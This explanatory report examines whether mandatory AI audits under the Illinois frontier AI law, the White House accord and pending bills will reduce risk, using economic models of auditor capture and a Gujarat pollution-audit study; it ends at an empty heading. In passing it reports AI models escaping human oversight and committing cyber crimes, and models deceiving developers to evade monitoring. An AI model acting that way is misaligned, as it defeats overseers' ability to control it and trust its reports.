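# Will mandatory AI audits reduce risk or become a compliance ritual?

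## What a mandatory AI audit is and which rules require one

In an AI audit, an outside party checks an AI developer's systems, practices or claims against stated criteria and writes a report. An audit is mandatory when a law requires it. Governments have only recently begun to write such laws for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Illinois enacted the first one in the United States in July 2026, and its audits start in 2028. Six large companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and bills before Congress would add further checks.

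Under most of these rules, the company being audited (the auditee) chooses and pays its own auditor, much as listed companies choose and pay the accountants who audit their finances. This "auditee-pays" arrangement is a reason to question whether AI audits will reduce the risk of harm or mainly produce reports and fees for auditors. The answer depends largely on the details of the rules.

### Audits, evaluations and certificates

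An evaluation tests what an AI system can do or tends to do. Researchers might ask a model laboratory questions about dangerous viruses, or watch whether it tries to get around a restriction. A developer can evaluate its own models without outside help, but an audit requires somebody outside the company to compare the facts with written criteria. The auditor may run evaluations as part of this work, or may only read documents and interview staff.

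Certification adds a formal declaration by a certifying body, usually valid for a fixed period, that a product or organisation meets a standard. Buyers or regulators may then rely on the certificate. Under the Illinois law, the lead auditor signs the report to certify its results, but nobody certifies the model, and the developer can keep selling it even if the report is unfavourable.

Much of the argument over AI audits concerns the process audit, which examines whether a company has procedures and follows them, not whether its system is safe. A developer with weak procedures can follow them fully, release a dangerous model and pass. The auditor has made no mistake in that case, because the criteria are at fault. A false pass, by contrast, occurs when an auditor gives a favourable report on something that does not meet the criteria.

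### One audit under the Illinois law

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, originally SB 315, describes each stage of an audit in enough detail that a reader can see how one would proceed before it happens.

The duty applies to "large frontier developers". The Act defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A developer of such a model is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in combined revenue in the previous calendar year. The first audit is due from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies, whichever is later, and the company must commission another every year. Because size is measured only by revenue, a laboratory that used investors' money to train a frontier model while it had little revenue would be exempt.

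The company then picks an auditor. Neither side may hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who know frontier-model safety. But no state body approves auditors, and nothing in the Act stops a company from replacing an auditor whose findings it disliked.

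The company largely sets the criteria. Each large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how it manages catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The developer decides what to promise in the framework, but it must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the risks of using models inside the company.

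If a company's framework promises to test every model before release for its ability to help with biological weapons, and to hold back any model that scores above a stated level, an auditor can ask for the test records and compare their dates with the release date. *Show Your Work* (2026), a commentary from NYU's Stern business school that favours the law, quotes a commitment that no record could show a company had breached: "we may also solicit external expert input". The Act lets the state fine a company that fails to comply with its own framework, so a lawyer who wants to limit the company's exposure has some reason to prefer the vaguer wording. A duty to publish and justify any material change within 30 days discourages a company from quietly weakening firm promises, but it doesn't make a company adopt them.

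The auditor gets "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of whatever the company has published under the Act. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. The clause mentions only materials, not staff or the models themselves, so an auditor who wanted to interview engineers or run tests would have to argue that the general wording allows it. No clause requires the auditor to test a model. The work must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", a phrase from financial accounting, where such standards are extensive. Standards for frontier AI are still being developed. NYU Stern calls the resulting audit "relatively modest", since it checks whether a company kept its promises, not whether the safeguards are good enough.

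The auditor's report must state whether the company substantially complied, describe and explain any material deviations, assess internal controls in detail, and list the methods used, the people involved and their conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The company makes the redactions itself and may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit.

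State officials may therefore never see the full text. *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a client note by the law firm DLA Piper, points out that the Act gives no state body an explicit right to the unredacted report. When officials ask for the report, the company must give them a copy "with redactions". The drafters seem to have foreseen that the state might obtain a full copy, perhaps in a lawsuit, because they exempted unredacted reports held by officials from freedom-of-information requests. The company must keep a full copy for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

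The auditor recommends improvements, but the Act does not oblige the developer to make them. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the maximum penalties as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the Attorney General can sue for them. For the smallest company the audit duty covers, $3 million is about 0.6 per cent of annual revenue. The penalties apply to a company that skips the audit, fails to publish a required document, makes a false statement about catastrophic risk, does not report a serious incident or does not follow its own framework. A critical audit is not itself a violation, though it could lead the Attorney General to one.

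### The White House accord

The commitment with the nearest deadline is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, after meeting President Trump, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed a short set of safety pledges. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the pledges cover internal controls on what models can do, staff with the power to enforce those controls, third-party assessment, and an independent board committee at each company to review progress. The White House announced no enforcement mechanism. Trump called the deal "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing, adding that outsiders would find it very hard to get into such complex models. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism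 and self-policing.

The deadlines were announced on 3 December. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold the first meeting of the board committee. This order is odd because the companies will write the standards themselves, and the standards are due a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. An auditor who signs a contract in December may not yet know the criteria.

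Stan also noted that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The White House says the auditor's task is "to monitor model safety", according to Reuters in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That could mean a permanent presence inside the company or one review a year. The list of deadlines includes no test of the auditor's independence, no right of access and no duty to show the report to anyone outside. As written, the Illinois audit is much better specified, though the accord has the advantage of starting a year earlier.

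### Bills in Congress and the states

Lawmakers elsewhere have mostly worked with a different model, in which a government licenses private bodies, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to examine AI developers. In June 2026 U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Large developers would have hired IVOs to audit them, which the federal government would have licensed and overseen. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

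The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July bill, expands on the idea and would put two separate checks on the biggest companies. The first is a yearly compliance audit, worded almost the same as Illinois's, but the auditor would also have access to personnel and systems. It would apply to developers with at least $1 billion in AI spending and more than $50 million in revenue over three years, which would cover heavily funded laboratories whose revenue is too low for the Illinois test.

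Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also have to retain an IVO to judge whether their frameworks and safeguards are adequate. Under the bill, mitigation is adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The IVO would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months, so the company could not soften the text first. An IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified fell short, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed to carry out. Under the July text, the Commerce Department would also receive unredacted copies of documents that a company published with redactions. The maximum penalty for breaching the reporting and compliance-audit rules would be $1 million per violation, with each day counted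 as a new violation, so a month's delay could cost ten times the Illinois maximum.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal bills that had been proposed by early December, none of which had become law. Trahan's revised version of the FRONTIER Act still relies on IVOs and contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also uses IVOs, but would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, departs furthest from the system in which the audited company pays its auditor. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models against government standards before internal or external use. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. None of the three bills would displace stronger state laws. If a federal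 rule requiring equivalent audits is adopted, Illinois law would let developers meet the state's requirement by complying with that rule.

New York came close to being first, because its legislature initially included an audit requirement in the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI law. The legislature removed it after months of negotiation in which, by NYU Stern's account, industry had heavy influence. In May 2026 Senator Gounardes introduced *S. 10373* (2026) in the New York State Senate to restore the requirement. The bill would have a verifier report every year on whether a developer kept to its framework, where the framework is too unclear to check, whether the company's redactions were lawful, and whether its public statements match the findings. Officials could inspect the unredacted report on request, and the verifier, not the developer, would publish the summary. Until 2029 companies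 could choose any verifier without a financial stake in them. After that they could use only verifiers with state accreditation, meaning formal approval by a body that sets standards for auditors. Virginia has taken a smaller step with a new law, SB 384, which directs officials to study whether a system of independent verification organizations (IVOs) would be feasible, according to DLA Piper.

### The European Union

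The EU's AI Act relies on conformity assessment, in which the provider of a high-risk system, such as software for hiring or credit scoring, shows that the system meets the Act's requirements before putting it on the market. For most high-risk uses, the provider may carry out the assessment itself. An outside body is involved mainly for certain biometric systems and for products, such as medical devices, that already need third-party approval. The assessment therefore resembles the Illinois audit less closely than the law firm Cooley suggests when it groups the two as part of a general move towards verification. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for most stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

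For the most capable general-purpose models, the relevant document is the EU's Code of Practice of July 2025, which companies sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to have independent external evaluators test models that pose systemic risk. They may skip this if the model is about as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and find none. The Code comes closer than Illinois to requiring tests of the model itself, but companies could use its exceptions often while evaluators are scarce.

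Older, narrower audit mandates include the EU Digital Services Act's audits of very large online platforms and New York City's bias audits of hiring software.

### The case for requiring audits

Supporters of mandatory audits argue that companies should not grade their own work. In September 2026, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund wrote to US Senate leaders that voluntary transparency extends "only as far as tech companies will allow" and that auditing must be both mandatory and independent. The signatories cited incidents that summer in which AI models escaped human oversight and committed what the signatories called cybersecurity crimes, as well as companies' incomplete disclosure of such events. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter (ARI, 2026).

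Audits can also check claims when the evidence is too dangerous to publish. A developer may announce that it guards its model weights well, or that its newest model failed to design a pathogen in testing. Outsiders cannot check either claim without the network details or the test questions, and publishing those would help thieves and bioterrorists. An auditor bound by confidentiality can examine the evidence and report whether the claim is true. This seems the strongest reason to require audits rather than disclosure alone, and it explains why the laws give auditors wide access but allow redactions in what the public sees. It works only if readers can trust the auditor, since they cannot repeat the check.

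Making the audit compulsory matters because a company could otherwise refuse one when it has something to hide, or show the auditor only its best-run department. The trade groups that opposed the Illinois bill, including NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, argued that a mandate was premature without certified auditors, agreed methods or settled safety standards. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the bill. NYU Stern replies that the period before 2028 leaves time to prepare, and that a legal requirement will prompt people to become auditors and develop methods. A mandate could plausibly increase the number of auditors, but demand alone will not make their methods good, because a company can satisfy the law with whatever audit the market offers.

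The Senate letter mainly called for binding safety standards written by the government, with audits alongside them. Illinois has adopted an audit requirement without such standards, so evidence about its law will be only partly relevant to the letter's proposal.

### Two kinds of capture

Critics of audit mandates have two distinct worries, client capture and opinion shopping. In client capture, auditors bend their findings to please the companies that pay them. For example, an auditor who wants the Illinois contract again in 2029 has a motive to describe a serious lapse in 2028 as a minor deviation. In opinion shopping, a developer replaces a critical auditor with one it expects to be more lenient.

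Auditor capture of the rules happens earlier, when officials or professional bodies write the audit requirement. Auditors shape the requirement to earn fees or shut out competitors, for instance by pressing for more frequent audits or for qualifications that only existing firms hold. Illinois's reference to "generally accepted" standards could allow this, because somebody has to write those standards for AI, and the firms that plan to sell the audits are obvious candidates.

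Auditors who flatter their clients and licensed firms that keep out competitors are different problems that need different remedies, and a remedy for one can worsen the other. If the state can withdraw an auditor's licence, the auditor risks losing it by flattering a client. But licensing also limits the number of firms that may compete, and the licensed firms will want a say in who else gets a licence. No frontier developer has yet gone through a mandatory audit in the United States, so for now the evidence for both worries comes from how auditors and licensed trades have behaved elsewhere.

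An audit can fail even when the auditor has not been captured. Ritual compliance means producing the documents, procedures and signatures a rule requires without affecting the risk the rule was meant to reduce. An honest, competent auditor who carefully applies a vague framework will produce ritual compliance.

### What a reduction in risk would look like

An audit reduces risk if harm becomes less likely or less severe than it would have been without the audit. It can do so directly, when the auditor finds a dangerous weakness, reports it, and the developer repairs it. The share of weaknesses that an audit removes in this way is a product:

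share removed = P(found) × P(reported, once found) × P(fixed, once reported)

If each of the three steps succeeds seven times in ten, the audit removes about a third of the weaknesses (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34). If any step almost never succeeds, the audit removes very few, however well the other two work. A developer that expects an audit may also fix weaknesses beforehand. An audit can also do harm if a false pass makes officials or customers less careful.

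Smaller incidents are a better measure of whether this is happening than catastrophes, since even one catastrophe would be too many and a run of years without any proves little. Illinois's emergency management agency must publish a report by 1 January 2029, and every year after that, with anonymised totals of the "critical safety incidents" it has reviewed. Theft of model weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring can count without any injury, if the episode shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The July text of the FRONTIER Act drops the injury condition for theft and loss of control, so its yearly totals would include many more near misses.

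Incident reporting begins in 2027 and audits begin in 2028. The agency's first report will probably pool both years unless officials choose to separate them, and pooled figures would not show whether incidents changed after audits began. The counts may also be very small. If developers reported four incidents in 2027 and two in 2028, the drop could be due to chance. Even with no change in the underlying rate, two or fewer of the six would fall in 2028 about one time in three. A good audit might also raise the count at first by uncovering incidents that would otherwise have stayed hidden.

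The audits themselves may provide more useful evidence. This would include how many serious weaknesses auditors find that the developer had missed, how many of those the developer fixes and how quickly, whether the developer delays any release to make a repair, and how often a later incident exposes a problem in something an auditor had passed. Illinois requires the auditor to list material deviations but doesn't require anyone to track what happens to them.

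## When an auditor gains by telling the truth

When a company pays for its own audit, it also decides whether to hire the auditor again, so an auditor who finds a serious weakness has a financial reason not to report it. Many auditors would report it anyway, out of professional pride or honesty. But a law has to work for a whole market over many years, so it makes sense to ask when telling the truth would pay even for an auditor who cared only about money.

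### The honesty condition

Suppose the auditor knows that a developer has failed to meet the criteria. An honest bad report costs the auditor s × R on average, where s is the added chance of losing the client because of the report and R is the future profit from that client. A false pass costs q × L on average, where q is the chance that somebody exposes it and L is what the auditor loses if that happens. Honesty pays when

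q × L > s × R

For example, if R is $5 million and s is 0.8, honesty costs the auditor $4 million. For honesty to pay, L must then exceed $80 million if the chance of exposure is 0.05, but only $20 million if the chance is 0.2.

Now suppose a public body assigns the auditor, so that a critical report raises the chance of losing the work by only 0.1. Honesty then costs the auditor $0.5 million. With the chance of catching a false pass, q, still at 0.05, the penalty L only has to exceed $10 million, one-eighth of the penalty needed when the client chooses the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a package of reforms that included assignment on pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, and found that the auditors reported more truthfully under it. Legal liability can raise L instead, and public inspection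 of auditors' work can raise q.

So far the auditor already knows the truth, but finding it out costs money. An auditor who skips the work and passes everybody saves the cost of a proper audit every time, and risks exposure only when there was something to find. If C is that saving and w is the chance that the developer really has failed, careful and honest work pays only when

q × L > s × R + C / w

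Suppose a proper audit costs $2 million more than a cursory one, and one developer in four has failed. The right-hand side then rises from $4 million to $12 million, and the L required at q = 0.05 from $80 million to $240 million. Cursory audits are hardest to deter when most developers are sound, because an auditor who passes them without checking will usually be right.

*Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz, 2004) mentions a real case of this kind. A German laboratory ran 40,000 unreliable tests for BSE ("mad cow disease"), and in January 2002 the government had to recall the meat of 26,000 cattle. Observers mainly blamed the laboratory's wish to cut costs, and the producers knew the testing was sloppy.

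### Why rare disasters discipline auditors weakly

A false pass on an AI developer may stay hidden for a long time. Unless a whistleblower or a later auditor reveals it, it comes to light only if the weakness causes visible harm and investigators connect that harm to something the auditor knew or should have known. Most broken promises are never exposed this way. If a developer skips a promised bioweapons test and the model happens to be harmless, outsiders may never learn that the test was skipped. Suppose the weakness has a 4 per cent chance of causing a visible incident, and investigators would blame the auditor in half of such cases. Then q is 0.02, and in the example above L must exceed $200 million.

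An auditor can't lose more than it has, so the severity of AI disasters doesn't necessarily make up for their rarity. If the whole firm, including its future profits, is worth $15 million, then L is at most $15 million, whether the accident does $20 million of damage or $1 billion. At q = 0.02, the firm's expected loss from a false pass is at most $300,000, far below the $4 million that honesty would cost it. A court could order a larger payment, but the firm would go bankrupt before paying it. Specialist AI auditors are likely to be small for some years, so this limit will probably matter in practice.

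Much of L is business that other clients would take away after a scandal, and an auditor of frontier AI has few potential clients. An auditor who worked for all six companies that signed the White House accord, at $5 million of future profit each, would lose $30 million if they all left, so honesty would pay only if q exceeded about 0.13. A firm that also audits banks and hospitals has more to lose, if those clients would care about a failure in AI.

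### What an honest auditor may leave out

Even an auditor who never lies may tell the public very little. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, studied a monopoly certifier. Quesada and Peyrache, in *Monopoly intermediary and information transmission*, describe a model in which sellers cannot prove their own quality, but the certifier can discover it and credibly commit to a rule for what to disclose. Lizzeri found a class of markets in which the certifier does best by revealing only whether quality exceeds a minimal standard, and can still keep a large share of the gains from trade.

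Suppose, for example, that products are worth anything from $0 to $100, spread evenly, and buyers assume that a product without a certificate is worthless. The certifier offers every seller the same certificate, so buyers learn nothing from it about any particular product. Certified products then sell for their average value, $50, and uncertified ones for nothing, so the certifier can charge almost $50. Even the seller of a $100 product pays, because going without would be worse.

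Illinois partly guards against this by requiring the report to contain more than a bare statement that the company "substantially complied." But the public sees only the redacted version.

Lizzeri also showed that competition among certifiers can lead to full disclosure if they keep their word. In that case, regulators might want to encourage as many auditors as possible. But competition has a serious drawback when certifiers can take bribes.

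### The price of an honest certificate

In Strausz's model, a new seller arrives each period with a product whose quality lies between 0 and 1 and is known only to the seller. A certifier offers honest certification at a price p, but can also offer to certify any product as top quality in return for a bribe. Buyers always discover the true quality after buying. If they find that the certifier lied, they never trust it again.

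The temptation depends on the price. Only sellers with a quality above 2p find honest certification worth buying, so uncertified products range from 0 to 2p and sell for their average, p. A product with a top certificate sells for 1. The largest bribe that such a seller would pay is therefore 1 − p. Leaving aside the cost of testing and any friction in paying bribes, the certifier stays honest when

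1 − p ≤ [δ / (1 − δ)] × p(1 − 2p)

Here δ is what a dollar of profit next period is worth to the certifier today. The right-hand side is the value of all the certifier's future honest profits. This is the honesty condition again, with a bribe in place of the lost client and q equal to 1.

At a price of 0.10, the certifier must be patient, with δ of at least 0.92. At 0.25, the price that would earn a monopolist the most if honesty weren't in doubt, 0.86 is enough. The requirement is lowest at a price of about 0.29. Strausz therefore concludes that honest certification needs high prices, sometimes above the normal monopoly price, because a higher price can shrink the bribe while reducing today's profit slightly.

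By the same calculation, a single certifier has more reason to be honest than one that shares the market. If two certifiers split the work evenly at a price of 0.25, each has half as much future profit to protect, and the required δ rises from 0.86 to 0.92. Certifiers that compete on price push it down to the lowest level at which buyers will still believe them. At that price, honesty is worthwhile only for a certifier with the entire market, so price competition ends in monopoly.

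Frontier AI auditing differs from the model because readers of an audit can't always discover the truth afterwards. If buyers caught only one false certificate in twenty, a lone certifier charging 0.25 would need a δ above 0.99. Strausz's conditions, already demanding, therefore understate the difficulty for AI. In Stolper's model, the certifier keeps issuing some inflated certificates in equilibrium, which seems closer to what we should expect when detection is unreliable.

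Strausz argues that the Sarbanes–Oxley Act may make capture worse. This American law separated auditing from consulting in 2002, after Arthur Andersen approved the false accounts of the energy company Enron. He reasons that the separation reduces the future income that an auditor protects by being honest. His argument seems doubtful for AI audits. Sellers in his main model appear only once, so none of them can threaten to withdraw next year's consulting contract. But a frontier developer buys an audit every year, and consulting for that developer raises R, which the auditor fears losing. His argument has more force when the consulting is for other clients, because that could raise L.

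### Shopping for the best report

A client can also get a misleading result even if nobody lies. In Skreta and Veldkamp's 2009 model, credit rating agencies report truthfully, but their information is imperfect and the company issuing a bond can choose which ratings to show. The noisier the information, the more the issuer gains by shopping around, at the expense of investors who take the published rating at face value.

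Suppose an honest auditor wrongly passes a failing developer 10 per cent of the time. A failing developer who hires three such auditors, whose errors are independent, and shows only the best result gets a pass 27 per cent of the time. If the error rate is 30 per cent, that rises to 66 per cent. Better tests would therefore reduce opinion shopping as well as honest mistakes. Illinois's duty to publish begins when the company receives the report, so a developer who dismissed an auditor before that point might have nothing to publish.

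*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2009; final version 2012) models both ratings shopping by issuers and dishonesty by agencies. It drew on evidence from the mortgage crisis. Agencies typically got paid only if the issuer used their rating, and the president of Moody's acknowledged "a lot of rating shopping". In a survey of 1,940 finance professionals, 11 per cent said they had seen an agency change a rating under outside pressure.

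In their model, half of all investments are good and never default, while bad ones default with probability p. The agency receives a signal about the investment that is correct with probability e. The issuer then either pays to publish the rating or suppresses it, and of course never pays to publish a bad one. If the agency gives a good rating despite a bad signal and the investment defaults, investors recognise the lie and ignore the agency from then on. The agency tells the truth only when

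fee < e × p × future profits

The chance that a lie is exposed is e × p. If the signal is right nine times in ten and bad investments default one time in ten, the agency stays honest as long as its fee is below 9 per cent of its future profits. If bad investments default only one time in a hundred, the limit falls to 0.9 per cent. For an AI auditor, the equivalent of a default is an accident, so the rarer accidents are, the smaller the fee that would make lying worthwhile. Bolton and colleagues concede that their assumption that investors can always spot the lie after a default is "somewhat extreme". If investors sometimes missed it, the agency would have even less reason to be honest.

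The agency can charge more for an inflated rating when a larger share of investors trust it without checking, so Bolton and colleagues expect more inflated ratings in booms, when fewer investors investigate. With two agencies, each has less to gain from inflating its ratings but probably also less future business to lose, so the effect on honesty is unclear. If the agencies behave the same way in both cases, two can leave investors worse off than one, because the issuer has more ratings to shop among. Bolton and colleagues cite a study by Becker and Milbourn, which found that ratings became friendlier to issuers and less informative as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share. They also cite Ashcraft and colleagues, who found signs of incentive problems in mortgage ratings but no general decline in standards, so the evidence on the crisis is more mixed than the usual account suggests.

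According to *Two-Sided Reputation in Certification Markets*, the entry of a second certifier strengthens discipline when each seller hires only one certifier, but can weaken it when sellers collect several certificates.

In the model by Bolton and colleagues, an up-front fee that doesn't depend on the rating makes the agency honest, and a duty to publish every rating stops the issuer from hiding bad ones. Illinois has the up-front fee in part, since the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. But the fee works in the model because the agency gains nothing more from a favourable rating, whereas an auditor in Illinois can still hope that a favourable result will win next year's contract. An agency that is paid whatever it finds also has less reason to investigate carefully, which is the problem of C in the diligence condition above.

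### Certificates that people buy because the law requires them

In all these models, clients pay for a certificate because somebody might believe it. Partnoy (1999), in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?*, argues that a legal requirement changes what the certifier sells. He thought that credit ratings were becoming less informative, but that the rating agencies prospered anyway because regulators had written ratings into their rules, so a good rating gave a bond's issuer and buyers legal advantages even if it contained no new information. He calls this advantage a "regulatory license".

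Partnoy illustrates the idea with an imaginary company that rates meat. At first, shoppers pay for its ratings only as long as they are accurate. Then the government forbids the sale of meat without a Grade A seal and approves a few companies to issue it. The approved companies can now charge more, because sellers must get the seal from one of them. Their reputation with shoppers no longer restrains them, so they can also put the seal on meat padded with fat and filler, as long as the government doesn't withdraw their approval.

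The history of bond ratings fits this fairly well. In 1931, shortly after the Great Crash damaged the agencies' record, an American bank regulator ruled that banks could value bonds rated BBB or better at cost, but had to write down weaker ones. A 1936 ruling barred banks from buying speculative bonds and referred the banks to the rating manuals. More than 1,000 of about 2,000 publicly traded issues failed the test, and issuers began to seek ratings before selling their bonds. Partnoy finds no reason to think that the ratings had improved. In the 1970s the US securities regulator went further and created a category of recognised agencies. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the regulator admitted the three incumbents at once, and only recognised agencies' ratings counted towards brokers' capital requirements.

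Mandatory AI audits also create customers who need a report whether or not anyone learns from it. A developer in Illinois that only wants to avoid a fine has no reason to pay extra for a well-respected auditor, and an auditor with a poor reputation can still sell it a legally valid report. This reduces L. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could restore some of L by threatening to take away an auditor's licence. Illinois can't make that threat because it doesn't license auditors.

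The analogy is limited because a bond issuer gets the legal advantage only if the rating is good, while a developer in Illinois satisfies the audit requirement even with a bad report. The mandate creates demand for reports whether or not they are favourable, and developers want favourable ones mainly because they fear bad publicity and the Attorney General. If a later law required a favourable audit before a model could be sold, Partnoy's argument would apply in full.

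### When reputation is enough

Certifiers usually answer such criticism by pointing to their reputation. Standard & Poor's told the US securities regulator in 2002 that its ratings business was "wholly dependent on continued market confidence". Strausz thinks documented cases of capture are fairly rare, and that the fall of Andersen shows how severely the public can punish it. The law required Andersen's audits, so a mandate doesn't necessarily remove the penalty for lying.

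*Rating Agencies* argues more formally that reputation keeps ratings sound in equilibrium, and that regulators' reliance on ratings has probably distorted them more than payment by issuers has. This is a good defence of having auditees pay in a voluntary market, but it is awkward for mandatory audits because it attributes the distortion to the same legal dependence that worried Partnoy.

An auditor's incentive to protect its reputation also changes over time. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, in *Ratings Quality Over the Business Cycle*, point out that the value of reputation to a rating agency depends on current fees, the probability of default and competition for skilled analysts, among other things. In a boom, with rich clients and no recent disasters, an AI auditor would have unusually little reason to protect its reputation. An auditor also has a reputation with its clients as well as its readers.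 In *Two-Sided Reputation in Certification Markets*, a reputation for accuracy attracts good sellers but can drive away bad ones, so a monopoly certifier sometimes earns more by becoming less accurate.

Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical appliances and other products, shows that reputation can work. Several insurance companies set it up in 1901, and by the early 1920s shoppers relied on its label, although no regulation required it. Partnoy regards it as a prominent example of a rater that earned trust without regulation, and considers it compatible with his theory. He adds that reputation only partly explains its later role, because American workplace-safety rules came to name it as an authorised tester. Its success fits the honesty condition. Insurers had their own money at stake, and a dangerous appliance in thousands of homes would soon cause fires and claims, so q was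 high. The laboratory also tested products from many manufacturers, so it could more easily refuse any one of them.

AI audits could work in a similar way for common failures such as leaks of customer data. A business customer would often discover a leak within months and could switch to another developer, so the developer would want an auditor that customers trust. But a false pass on bioweapons safeguards mostly endangers people who never bought the product or read the audit, and they would learn that the auditor had lied only after the harm had happened.

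## Who chooses and pays the auditor

When reputation is too weak to keep auditors honest, a government can change who hires them. The best evidence that this works comes from Gujarat, India, where Duflo and colleagues took the choice of auditor away from polluting factories, then measured both the auditors' honesty and the factories' pollution.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the state's High Court ordered highly polluting plants to get an outside audit every year, because government inspections seemed to be failing. Each plant hires and pays its auditor. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sends a report to the plant and the state pollution board.

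The system was strict on paper. Each four-person audit team needed degrees in specified subjects and had to renew its certification every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The board could strike off an auditor who filed inaccurate reports. It could also close a plant that filed no report, or cut off its water and electricity. Illinois's AI law has no equivalent of most of these rules.

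Auditors charged so little that many apparently weren't doing the work. Plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, and plants that disclosed a payment had paid about $480 on average. Taking and analysing all the samples at a textile plant, by far the most common kind in the study, cost about $800. An honest auditor would usually have lost money at these prices, so some auditors presumably invented their readings. The pollution board considered the reports useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality. Industry had sued to abolish the audits, arguing that the board did not follow them up, but lost.

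Duflo and colleagues worked with the board on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They chose 233 at random for a reformed audit in 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the old rules as a control group. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool, which the researchers had raised for the study, paid the auditor a flat $900 per plant. This covered the average cost of an honest audit and left a small profit.
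- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings. They measured the same pollutants in the same places, without warning, typically ten days after the auditor. These repeats are called back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

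Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise back-checks at control plants, which showed how inaccurate audits were under the old system. Auditors reported that 93 per cent of these plants met the legal limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant, but the back-checks found 59 per cent of them over it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with only 19 per cent of the back-check readings. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors reported, probably because it cost less to invent an unremarkable reading than to take a real one.

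Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of readings at control plants were false passes. The reform cut that share by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent. Better recruitment can't explain much of the change, because some firms audited plants in both groups at the same time and reported more violations at those under the new rules. Some false reporting continued at the reformed plants, where 39 per cent of auditors' particle readings fell just under the limit, compared with 14 per cent of back-checks.

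The reformed plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of control plants. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary. For organic waste in untreated discharges, 0.21 standard deviations would be about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit of 30.) Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and nearly all of it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

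The board's penalties probably explain this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off power in more than 70 per cent of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent of cases where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit. Plants cleaned up where an honest report was likely to bring such action. The average effect also depends heavily on a few plants with extreme readings, and capping the highest 1 per cent of readings roughly halves it. Duflo and colleagues argue that those readings were genuine, since the same plants had long records of violations.

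The reform cost an estimated $1,300 per plant, and the estimated benefit from lower pollution was $7,300. Both estimates are tentative, and the cost figure leaves out part of what plants spent on cleaning up.

### Which part of the reform worked

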